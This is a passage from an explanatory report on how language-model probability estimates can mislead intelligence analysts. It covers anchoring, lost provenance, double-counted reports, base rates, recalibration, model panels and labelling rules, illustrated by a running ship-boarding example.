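Rejecting a correct assessment can do as much harm as trusting a wrong one. Kahn and colleagues cite the USS Vincennes, a US warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. In their account, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected this. They also cite earlier research in which people made more errors by over-relying on consistently accurate automation than on automation whose accuracy varied. If this holds for language models, more accurate tools could leave analysts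 less alert to the occasional bad estimate.

### Whether a number anchors experts

Anchoring is the tendency to rely too heavily on the first piece of information received. Hughes and colleagues give a hypothetical example in which an AI-based report predicts an imminent attack and continues to shape decision-makers' view of the threat even after human analysts suggest a lower risk.

A simple experiment could directly test how far a model's estimate moves analysts' own estimates toward it. Researchers could give intelligence analysts the same file on a ship, tell half of them that a model's estimate was 40% and the other half that it was 90%, and compare the analysts' own estimates. Evidence of this kind is hard to find. The experiments on film trivia and aircraft tested whether people accept an answer, not how far a percentage moves an expert's own estimate.

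The closest evidence on skilled forecasters shows no clear sign that language models influence their forecasts. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) took 179 questions that were open on Metaculus both before and after ChatGPT's launch in November 2022 and checked whether the crowd's forecasts had moved toward those of three language models. The crowd's forecasts had moved toward the models', but also toward the eventual outcomes. After adjusting for the movement toward outcomes, Spiro estimated that the crowd moved about 0.2 points for every 10 points between its forecast and the models', which could easily be due to chance.

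The study had only about a 23% chance of detecting an effect of that size, so it could have missed a real one. A bigger problem is that no forecaster could have seen the model forecasts. The "after" forecasts begin in February 2023, about two months after ChatGPT appeared, but the model forecasts came from GPT-4o and other models that did not exist then. The result therefore gives little reassurance about an analyst in 2026 who reads a model's 70% estimate before forming a view.

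### How an estimate loses its origin

Suppose an analyst asks a tool about the ship, receives "72%" and writes in a draft that the ship "likely" carries missile parts. An editor shortens the draft and cuts the note that a model supplied the estimate. A second analyst, working on the same smuggling network, cites the finished report and records the likelihood as 65%, the middle of the British range for "likely". The 65% appears to come from a human assessment, although nobody has invented anything, and the second analyst has no reason to ask how the first arrived at "likely".

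The UK government's *PHIA Common Analytical Standards* (2025), which apply across British intelligence assessment, require assessments to be auditable, with full references to the evidence behind each judgment. An assessment of the ship would have to cite the answer in which the model wrote the number, as well as the documents the tool retrieved.

Lowering a report's classification can also remove the basis for an estimate. In AP's *As the Pentagon pushes for battlefield AI, some military leaders urge caution* (2026), the head of Air Force Special Operations Command describes how troops used AI "bots" during the Iran war to turn top secret intelligence into secret-level text within seconds, so that they could share it with drone operators. Text at the lower level normally has to leave out details that would reveal a source. The operators get the intelligence faster, but if the original said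 that a likelihood depended on one informant, the secret-level version may omit that.

### When a percentage crosses a threshold

Organizations often use a rule to turn probabilities into actions. For example, a navy might board any ship with at least a 70% chance of carrying missile parts. In the earlier invented example, the tokens "70", "75" and "80" have a combined probability of 62%. If the tool samples its answers from these probabilities, about 62% of runs would lead to a boarding and most of the others would not, even though the evidence is the same each time. An officer who favored boarding and asked three times would have about a 95% chance of getting at least one answer that met the threshold.

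Setting a sensible threshold for boarding ships means weighing expected gains against expected losses, which requires probabilities that match actual frequencies. Suppose that stopping a ship with missile parts gains 3 points and boarding an innocent one loses 7. At a true probability of 70%, the expected gain and loss are both 2.1 points, so the threshold should be 70%. If ships that the tool rates at 70% carry parts only half the time, each boarding loses 2 points on average, even though the crew followed the rule exactly.

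In effect, the officials in the British exercise used two thresholds, a low one for investigating further and a high one for acting. An unfounded estimate of 70% wastes some time if it only leads to another satellite pass, but it can start a confrontation if a commander relies on it to order a ship boarded.

### One estimate counted twice

Two reports that agree can justify more confidence than either one alone. Suppose the chance that the ship carries missile parts starts at 50%, or odds of 1 to 1. A report that would raise this to 70% on its own multiplies the odds by 7/3. If a second report of equal strength comes from independent evidence, it multiplies them by 7/3 again:

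1 × 7/3 × 7/3 = 49/9,

or odds of about 5.4 to 1, which is a probability of about 84%. But if both reports repeat the same model output, the second adds no evidence, and the probability should stay at 70%.

| Reports giving 70% | Justified probability if independent | Justified probability if all repeat one output |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 70% |
| 2 | 84% | 70% |
| 3 | 93% | 70% |
| 4 | 97% | 70% |

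Mistaking four copies of a report for independent reports would turn "likely" into "almost certain" on Directive 203's scale. The 70% may also be unfounded, in which case even the last column is too generous.

The combined probability also depends on the base rate. If 70% of comparable ships carry missile parts and two reports each give 70%, the reports have added nothing to the base rate, and the combined probability remains 70% even if the analysts worked separately. Multiplying the odds as if both reports had started from 50% would count the base rate twice as new evidence.

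Copies of an estimate can be hard to recognize. Two offices may put the same question to the same tool and get answers in different words. An analyst may read the model's estimate of 70%, think it over and agree, so that the file appears to contain separate machine and human estimates. If the model's number anchored the analyst, the human estimate is partly a copy. The standard defense is to trace each report to its source, but this fails if the finished reports no longer show that a model was used.

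Asking a different model is only a partial remedy, because different models' errors were also correlated in the Polymarket study. Spiro found an even higher average correlation, 0.77, among the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 Metaculus questions. Some correlation is unavoidable, because when an unlikely event happens, all sensible forecasters will have given it too low a probability, even if they worked independently. But Spiro cites a typical correlation of only 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. Separate 70% estimates for the ship from three models therefore probably justify a much lower probability than the 93% in the table, especially if all three models were given the same files.

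### Whether AI distorts or corrects analysts' judgment

A broader argument from the US intelligence profession's debate in June 2026 is that generative AI changes how analysts reason as well as how fast they work. Earlier technology mostly gave them more data to interpret themselves. A language model also suggests hypotheses, summarizes the arguments and proposes how to frame the question, so it can influence an assessment before the analyst has reached any conclusion. If the tool's first answer about the ship lists "missile parts" and "machinery", the analyst may never consider that the ship is a decoy.

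On this view, analysts gradually shift to judging the machine's reasoning, and they judge it leniently when they are busy. Junior analysts may learn less because they have fewer discussions with experienced colleagues, and offices that use the same tools may drift toward the same mainstream interpretation. Proposed remedies include recording which parts of an assessment came from AI and which prompts produced them, protecting dissent, and using several models alongside human judgment. The correlated errors that Spiro measured suggest that, in the last remedy, human judgment matters more than the number of models.

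This is a plausible account of what may happen, not a measured effect on analysts' work. One objection is that human judgment has its own biases, which a good machine estimate can correct. Researchers who scored Canadian analysts' forecasts found that the analysts expressed more doubt than their record justified, so a well-calibrated tool might have made their assessments more useful. Hughes and colleagues note that research in many fields has found that statistical tools improve human decisions. However, those tools typically calculate their answers from past cases, while a chatbot's unsupported percentage has no such basis.

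The best direct evidence for the reply comes from forecasting. In *AI-Augmented Predictions*, Schoenegger, Park and colleagues (2024) had 991 people forecast six quantities in November 2023, including the number of migrants who would reach Europe by sea in December and the dollar's value in rubles at year's end. One group could consult a GPT-4-Turbo model that was told to follow the habits of superforecasters. Another could consult the same model, but told to be overconfident and ignore base rates. The control group had a weaker model that was told not to make forecasts.

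Compared with the control group, the average error was 24% lower with the careful GPT-4-Turbo assistant and 28% lower with the biased one, though the difference between the two could be due to chance. One question, about computing power on the Bitcoin network, strongly affected the results. Without it, the careful assistant reduced the error by 41% and the biased one by 29%.

The deliberately bad adviser was surprisingly helpful. When the researchers asked it directly for forecasts, it overestimated migrant arrivals by 471% and commercial flights by 46%. It probably helped because many people had no idea of the right order of magnitude, and anchoring on even a poor figure kept them from guessing something wildly wrong. The benefit would be smaller for the ship, because a probability can't be wrong by a factor of a thousand when the true figure is near 50%.

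The experiment also tested whether consulting the same assistant could make people's errors more alike, worsening the group's combined forecast even as individual forecasts improved. Schoenegger and colleagues found no consistent evidence of this, nor that weaker forecasters gained more than stronger ones. Their participants were online volunteers, and the comparison group used a weaker model rather than working alone. The systems that matched professional forecasters in 2026 should give better advice than GPT-4-Turbo did, but it would take a trial to show whether that advice improves intelligence analysts' estimates.

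## Methods that give an estimate a basis

Suppose a navy uses an analysis tool to read cargo manifests and flag any that seem to hide weapons parts. One manifest in 10,000 hides them. The tool flags 99% of these, but it wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones. (These figures are invented.) The chance that a flagged ship carries weapons parts is then about 1%, though an officer who knows the tool's error rates might conclude that it almost certainly does.

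Counts for a million manifests make this easier to see.

| | Hiding weapons parts | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| All manifests | 100 | 999,900 | 1,000,000 |
| Flagged manifests | 99 | 9,999 | 10,098 |

Only 99 of the 10,098 flagged manifests (0.98%) are from ships carrying weapons parts. The tool is still useful, because a flagged ship is 98 times as likely to carry them as a ship picked at random. But a commander who boarded every flagged ship would search about a hundred harmless ones for each one that carried parts.

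The answer depends heavily on the base rate, and a second source can change it just as much. The last column below shows the answer if a port scanner with the same error rates as the tool also flags the ship.

| Base rate | Chance after the tool's flag | Chance after both flags |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 1% | 50% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 9% | 91% |
| 1 in 100 | 50% | 99% |
| 1 in 10 | 92% | 99.9% |

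Each flag multiplies the odds by 99, because it is 99 times as common on ships with parts (99%) as on harmless ones (1%). The second flag has this effect only if the scanner's mistakes are independent of the tool's. Running the tool again on the same manifest would add very little evidence, since it would probably misread the same technical term twice.

Kucharski's *Small hallucinations, big problems* does the same calculation for a model that searches the day's news for an event with a 1 in 1,000 chance of having happened. With a 1% error rate, ten out of eleven flags are false. Kucharski took the 1% from a ranking of models by how often they make things up in short summaries, which is a rough stand-in. A model that invents a detail will seldom invent the exact event someone is looking for, so the real rate of false alarms could be much lower, and an agency would have to measure it.

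The calculation is coherent, its steps can be checked, and rewording the question to an analyst doesn't change the counts. Its calibration depends on the three rates it uses. The catch rate of 99% is the hardest to measure, because a random sample of 10,000 manifests would contain only about one with hidden parts. The navy would have to test the tool on smugglers it has already caught, who may be clumsier than those it hasn't caught.

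### Bayesian networks

A Bayesian network extends this calculation to many linked pieces of evidence. Each node in the diagram stands for something uncertain, such as what the ship carries or whether its tracking signal is off. Arrows show which nodes depend on which, and a table at each node gives its probabilities for every combination of states of the nodes that point to it. A program combines the tables by the rules of probability, so the results are coherent, and anyone can inspect or change the numbers.

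An explicit structure doesn't guarantee a better forecast. *Improving Geopolitical Forecasts with Bayesian Networks* (Martin, 2026) tested such networks on 694,442 forecasts people made for the Good Judgment Project, the team that identified the superforecasters. The 303 questions included whether Serbia would become an official candidate for EU membership by the end of 2011. The networks used up to four facts about each forecast: its probability, its distance from the crowd's forecast, the time left before the deadline and the forecaster's past accuracy. Martin compared the networks with a weighted average of the crowd's forecasts, adjusted to be more extreme, and with logistic regression, a standard statistical method.

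| Method | Chance of rating an event that happened above one that didn't |
|---|---|
| Adjusted crowd average | 98.5% |
| Best Bayesian network | 94.0% |
| Best logistic regression | 83.9% |

Networks with arrows between the four facts did no better than networks that treated the facts as unrelated. Martin suggests the crowd average already contained most of the same information. The networks also had to sort probabilities into a few bins, and reducing the number of bins from 120 to 10 discarded about 40% of the information the forecast value shared with the other variables.

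The study shows that an elaborate, fully transparent method can perform worse than an average. It can't show whether a network of causes would outperform a chatbot's guess, because it used no language model and its nodes described forecasters instead of causes such as troop movements or sanctions. It also measured ranking, not calibration.

A language model's output also needs converting before a network can use it. *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation* (2026) argues that token probabilities are not the kind of probabilities a network requires, and that a model's reading of a document should shift the odds at a node instead of fixing it as true. For example, if a model reads a manifest as listing missile parts, the network should multiply the odds that it does by how much more often the model gives that reading for manifests that list them than for manifests that don't, as with the factor of 99 above.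 According to the paper, nobody yet knows when token probabilities could supply this factor. Until then, someone has to measure the model's error rates on documents with known contents.

### Panels of models

The Delphi method, which the RAND Corporation developed in the 1950s, collects expert estimates when nobody can measure the answer. The experts give independent estimates with written reasons, a facilitator circulates an anonymous summary, and the experts revise. A three-round study typically takes three to four months. In *Scalable Delphi*, Lorenz and Fritz (2026) gave all the roles to language models. A typical panel had five personas, including a malware specialist and a former intelligence analyst.

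Many questions of this kind have answers that can't be checked, just as nobody will learn what an unboarded ship carried. The researchers therefore had the panels estimate a figure they could check, an AI agent's success rate on a set of cybersecurity tasks, given the results of other agents. Panels of GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1 had calibration errors of 1.6 to 4.1 percentage points. Their estimates were off by 4.5 to 6.1 points on average, compared with 12 to 20 points for guessing the average of the other agents.

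These results are very good, but they provide little evidence about the Delphi procedure itself, because the panels in this test gave only one round of estimates and did not exchange views. The panels also relied on knowing which agents they were judging. When the researchers hid the names of the agents and the tests, the estimates had almost no relation to the results. A panel would have no such knowledge of an obscure shipping company.

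The panelists' ranges of plausible values were much less reliable than their central estimates. The true value fell inside a panelist's range in only 39% to 80% of cases, depending on the test. An analyst who copied "60% to 75%" from such a panel into an assessment would lead readers to underestimate how far off the estimate might be.

Agreement among the panelists isn't much reassurance either. In a study of ransomware risk, personas that ran on the same model differed by 2.4 points on average in the first round and by 0.5 after reading the summary. The same persona on two different models differed by 4.8 points at first and 4.4 afterward. Five personas on one model are therefore closer to one opinion than to five. Lorenz and Fritz advise judging uncertainty by the first-round spread and the disagreement between models.

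The panels' written record did help the researchers find a mistake that they could not have found from the numbers alone. In the ransomware study, both panels gave surprisingly low estimates of how much victims would pay. Their reasoning showed that most panelists had started by multiplying a typical payment of $550,000 by the 30% of victims who pay, which gives $165,000, although the question was only about victims who pay. Once the researchers made that condition explicit, GPT-5.1's estimates came within 6% of the human experts' median.

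A panel therefore provides a partial record of how an estimate was reached and, for some cybersecurity questions, evidence of calibration. Its estimates may still be incoherent, because the panelists can give contradictory answers to related questions.

### Averaging many answers

A method that takes less work is to ask a model the same question several times and average the answers. If three runs give the ship a 60%, 70% and 80% chance of carrying missile parts, the average is 70%.

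| Outcome | Average squared error of the three runs | Squared error of their average, 70% |
|---|---|---|
| Parts on board | 0.097 | 0.090 |
| No parts | 0.497 | 0.490 |

Averaging improves the score by about 0.007 whatever the ship carries. The gain equals the variance of the answers, a measure of how much they differ, so it can't be negative and is zero if every run gives the same answer. Averaging makes an estimate more stable but doesn't remove errors that all the runs share.

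The gain from averaging forecasts varies a lot. *AIA Forecaster* reports that a simple average of independent forecasts did far better than a single one, and that more elaborate ways of averaging added little. In *CHAIN* (2026), which tested DeepSeek-V3 on eight sets of questions, averaging five forecasts reduced the calibration error only from 15.2 to 14.9 points and the Brier score from 0.235 to 0.231. The paper's own method, which works through causes and their order in time, reached about 8.1 points and 0.199 with roughly the same number of calls to the model. Developers tend to test a method where it does well, but this is some evidence that adding structure can help more than adding samples.

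Averaging answers from several models works best when they make different mistakes. The survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) notes that a weaker forecaster with unrelated errors can add more than a stronger one that repeats the others' answers. It also cites evidence that giving each forecaster different material prevents herding. For example, one model could read the ship's manifest, another could examine the ship's route, and a third could examine its owner's history.

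Adding more forecasters can also make a good forecast worse. *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (2026) describes a tournament on the prospects of business ventures in which every combination tested, whether of models, people or both, did worse than the best single model, Gemini 2.5 Pro. But the researchers knew which model was best only after the results came in. An agency has to choose beforehand, so an average may still be the safer option.

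### Recalibrating on past questions

If a model is regularly overconfident, its users can correct for this. They collect its past probabilities and the outcomes, fit a formula that would have brought the two into line, and apply that formula to new answers. The most common version, Platt scaling, works on the odds:

new odds = *c* × (old odds)^*a*

The past questions determine *a* and *c*. The leading models in KalshiBench were right only about 75% of the time when they expressed 95% confidence. Setting *c* to 1 and *a* to 0.37 would correct this by turning 95% (odds of 19 to 1) into about 75% (3 to 1). It would also turn 70% into 58% and leave 50% unchanged.

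A value of *a* above 1 pushes probabilities away from 50% instead. The average estimate of many people who each have part of the information tends to be too cautious, so Martin used 1.5 for the human crowd, which turns 70% into 78%. The same setting would make an overconfident chatbot's estimates worse. Each source of estimates, and each new version of a model, therefore needs its own correction.

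*Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) tested recalibration on seven models. Recalibration lowered the Brier scores of the four models without task-specific training by 0.077 to 0.102, a very large improvement, but made almost no difference for the three with such training. *AIA Forecaster* matched the superforecasters only after its developers added Platt scaling, a recalibration method.

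Recalibration hardly changes how a model ranks events by likelihood. If a tool gives every ship a 70% chance of carrying missile parts and half of them do, recalibration will change every estimate to 50%, which still doesn't help a captain choose which ship to board.

Recalibration can also make estimates worse. Among the methods that *CHAIN* compared, Platt scaling had a Brier score of 0.267, worse than the 0.25 from always answering 50%. A formula fitted to past questions may not suit new ones, so an agency should test it on questions not used in the fitting. The agency should check the Brier score as well as the calibration error, because improving one does not guarantee improving the other, as *Two Heads Are Better Than One* (2026) points out.

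Recalibration helps with only one of the four tests, calibration. The corrected 58% comes with no more record of how it was reached than the original 70% did, except for the formula. For questions like what a ship is hiding, there may be too few known outcomes to fit the formula.

### Combining people and machines

*The hybrid confirmation tree* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) studies a rule for yes-or-no decisions. A person and a machine decide independently. If they agree, their answer stands, and if they don't, a second person breaks the tie. At least one person therefore approves every decision.

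If each person is right with probability *h*, the machine is right with probability *m*, and their errors are independent, the rule gives the right answer with probability

*hm* + *h*²(1 − *m*) + *h*(1 − *h*)*m*.

The terms cover the cases where the first person and the machine are both right, where only the machine is wrong, and where only the first person is wrong. If people are right 70% of the time and the machine 80%, the rule is right 82.6% of the time, which is better than the machine alone or a majority vote of three people (78.4%). The rule also uses fewer people per decision, 1.4 on average compared with 2.4 for the majority vote, since the last person votes only to break a tie. But if the machine is right 90% of the time, the rule is right only 86.8% of the time, so involving people lowers accuracy.

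Berger and colleagues applied the rule to six existing datasets, including two on geopolitical forecasts. The rule was more accurate than the three-person majority by 4.5 percentage points on ForecastBench questions, where the machine was Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and by 10.4 points on questions from an earlier forecasting competition, where the machine was a statistical model. But in all six datasets it was less accurate than the machine alone, partly because people and machines tended to make the same mistakes. An agency might still accept the lower accuracy so that a person approves each boarding.

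The rule produces a decision instead of a probability. It converts the machine's estimate to a yes or no at a cutoff, so 55% and 95% can count the same. The agency can choose the cutoff to suit the stakes, and at the strictest setting both people must say yes before a boarding.

Other evidence on mixed groups is divided. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) describes research by Abels and Lenaerts, who found that mixed groups of 2 to 16 members beat groups of only people or only models. They attribute this to people's more varied answers and individual models' higher accuracy. In the venture tournament, however, the best human expert and the best model combined did worse than the model alone.

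The people in the group may matter more than the choice of model. *Human Capital, Not Model Benchmarks, Predicts Hybrid Intelligence in Forecasting* (2026) studied 26 three-person teams forecasting live Polymarket questions, 14 of which had access to a language model. Some participants with access adopted the model's answer with little thought of their own, some used it to check a guess they had already made, and others reasoned back and forth with it. The researcher identified these styles afterward rather than assigning them at random, so the study can't show which works best.

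### Automatic checks for hallucinations

Several companies sell software that checks a model's answer against source documents. Adams and Banerjee (2026) describe HemingwAI, a system that their employer, the contractor ASRC Federal, built for military use. The software splits an answer into claims, retrieves passages relevant to each, and marks each claim as supported, contradicted or unverifiable. In one demonstration, a model expanded the abbreviation PIR as "Productive Intelligence Requirement". HemingwAI marked this as a contradiction and linked to the paragraph with the correct term, "Priority Intelligence Requirements".

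On a public set of questions and answers, some with hallucinations, HemingwAI was 11% to 21% better at telling right answers from wrong ones than Llama 3.2, a small model that judged the answers on its own. The developers ran the comparison themselves, on random samples of 100 from about 15,000 items. Their pilot used Army manuals, which are a fairly easy case because a manual is the authority on Army doctrine, whereas an informant's report about a ship can be wrong.

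HemingwAI also gives each answer a "confidence score", which readers could easily mistake for a probability. It is the share of claims that the software could match to a source. If an assessment of the ship made 22 claims and the sources supported all of them except "the crates contain missile parts", it would score 95%, even though that claim is the reason for boarding.

This score is not a calibrated likelihood. It isn't analytic confidence either, because it does not measure how good the sources are. If a partner's report contains a baseless 70%, a checker could mark the figure as supported. The software might still help with unfounded estimates. If no source or calculation contains the 70%, a checker should mark it as unverifiable, and the analyst would know to ask where it came from. The developers' tests did not cover this use. Such a check adds links to the trail but can't show whether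 an estimate is coherent, stable or calibrated.

### Permission to decline

The simplest way to avoid an unfounded number is to let the tool leave it out. Kent advised analysts to give no odds when the evidence did not support any, and a template can allow this by accepting "no basis for an estimate" in the likelihood field.

When a question falls outside the documents it covers, HemingwAI returns a notice that it lacks the knowledge or verified sources to answer. Adams and Banerjee show one example but don't report how often the system declines when it should, or how often it declines questions it could have answered. Its refusals depend partly on written instructions to the model, which may not be enough. In experiments by Kalai and colleagues, leading models answered too often even when told the penalty for errors.

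A stricter method would use the tool's log, which records whether a number came from a retrieved report or a calculation. If it came from neither, and the tool has no record of scored estimates on similar questions, the software could leave the probability field blank. The analyst could then ask for more intelligence, or make an estimate and take responsibility for it.

A tool that always declines to give a number does not help a commander who has to make an urgent decision. An agency should therefore record how many questions a tool declines alongside its Brier score on the questions it answers. Otherwise a developer could improve the score by having the tool answer only easy questions.

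### What the rules require

The most detailed published US rule is ODNI's *ICD 505 Artificial Intelligence*, a directive issued in January 2025, with later technical amendments. It covers two of the three practices that would help readers most.

| Practice | What Directive 505 requires |
|---|---|
| Labeling machine output | Agencies must tell recipients when AI produced or substantially influenced the data they receive, unless security or the protection of sources prevents this |
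| Linking output to its sources | Agencies must keep data traceable from input to output "to the maximum extent practicable" |
| Scoring estimates against outcomes | No specific requirement |

The directive also requires agencies to audit their AI systems periodically, test them for unexpected changes in performance, and let staff challenge or reject their findings. An agency could include calibration in its audits, but it could also comply by checking only whether the system runs as expected. Most of the directive does not apply to free public AI that staff use unmodified and on the same terms as everyone else, so the labeling rule may not cover an estimate from an ordinary web chatbot.

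Other rules deal with citations. In *Sourcing Requirements for Disseminated Analytic Products*, ODNI sets out how finished analysis must refer to its sources and asks agencies to report new kinds of source that do not fit the format. According to Federal News Network, ODNI added a standard in December 2024 for citing open-source and commercial information, and the standard also covers AI-powered services. MeriTalk reports that these services include generative AI tools. Such a citation would show a reader that the 70% came from a chatbot, but not whether the chatbot had any basis for it.

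According to ExecutiveGov, the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyzes satellite images, already uses a standard template to prominently label "machine-generated GEOINT" that no person has touched. This label would not fit most assessments, which mix the work of people and machines. A more useful label for the ship estimate would describe the number itself: "70%, written by a language model, no calculation, no scored record on cargo questions."

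These rules may change. In March 2026, ODNI was developing a policy framework and standards to speed up AI adoption, according to Defense One's *ODNI is building a framework to boost spy agencies’ AI adoption* (2026). The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), a bill from May, has sections on analytic standards, AI guidance and "clear labeling" of AI outputs. The labeling section concerns targeting, not assessments in general.

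Britain's published standards require an auditable trail for each judgment, but its public guidance on uncertainty doesn't mention AI.

Even where a rule exists, agencies may not know how to check that a tool follows it. Air University's open research question about Directive 203 covers objectivity, political independence and traceability to sources. It doesn't mention calibration, so tools could still give unfounded probabilities even if the question were fully answered.

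### When structure disguises a guess

These methods can make a guess look rigorous. The risk is greatest when the same model supplies both the structure and the numbers. *ANCHOR* (2026) describes a system that builds a Bayesian network for each question and asks a language model for the probabilities in it, which avoids the need to collect data.

Suppose a model supplies three numbers for a network about the ship: a 5% base rate for carrying missile parts, a 90% chance that a ship carrying them has its tracking signal off, and a 20% chance that any other ship does. (These figures are invented too.) For a ship with its signal off, the network gives a 19% chance of missile parts. If the model had supplied 10% instead of 20% for the other ships, the result would be 32%. If it had also supplied a base rate of 10%, the result would be 50%. The arithmetic is correct each time, but without data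 there is no way to choose among the three results.

An analyst can partly remedy this problem by varying each input over its plausible range, as in this example, and reporting how far the answer moves. A commander learns much more from a range of 19% to 50% than from 19% alone, and the analyst learns which input is most worth checking. An analyst cannot do this with a chatbot's bare 70%, because it comes with no inputs to vary. But the network does not give the estimate a basis until someone replaces the guessed inputs with measured ones or scores the network's answers on similar questions.

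### Whether people pass the same tests

Human estimates mostly fail these tests too, since Directive 203 requires no running record of accuracy. Lorenz and Fritz compared two panels of human experts who had answered the same questions about malware, and found that the panels' estimates differed by 16.6 points on average. The estimates from GPT-5.1's panel differed from those of one human panel by only 5.0 points.

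It would be unreasonable to reject a tool with a good scored record in favor of an analyst who has none. But this objection is a reason to score both people and machines, and governments know how to do so. Martin notes that US intelligence funded the tournament that the Good Judgment Project won, and that Britain has since run its own forecasting platform, Cosmic Bazaar. According to Martin, the project's forecasters were more accurate than professional analysts with access to classified information.

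Another reason to test models before analysts is that a popular model can repeat the same error in thousands of offices, while an analyst's bad habit affects a few dozen assessments a year. Models are also much easier to test, because analysts would not tolerate the repetition involved. An agency can ask a model the same 500 questions in three wordings overnight, ask about the opposite of each event, and repeat the whole test when a new version arrives.
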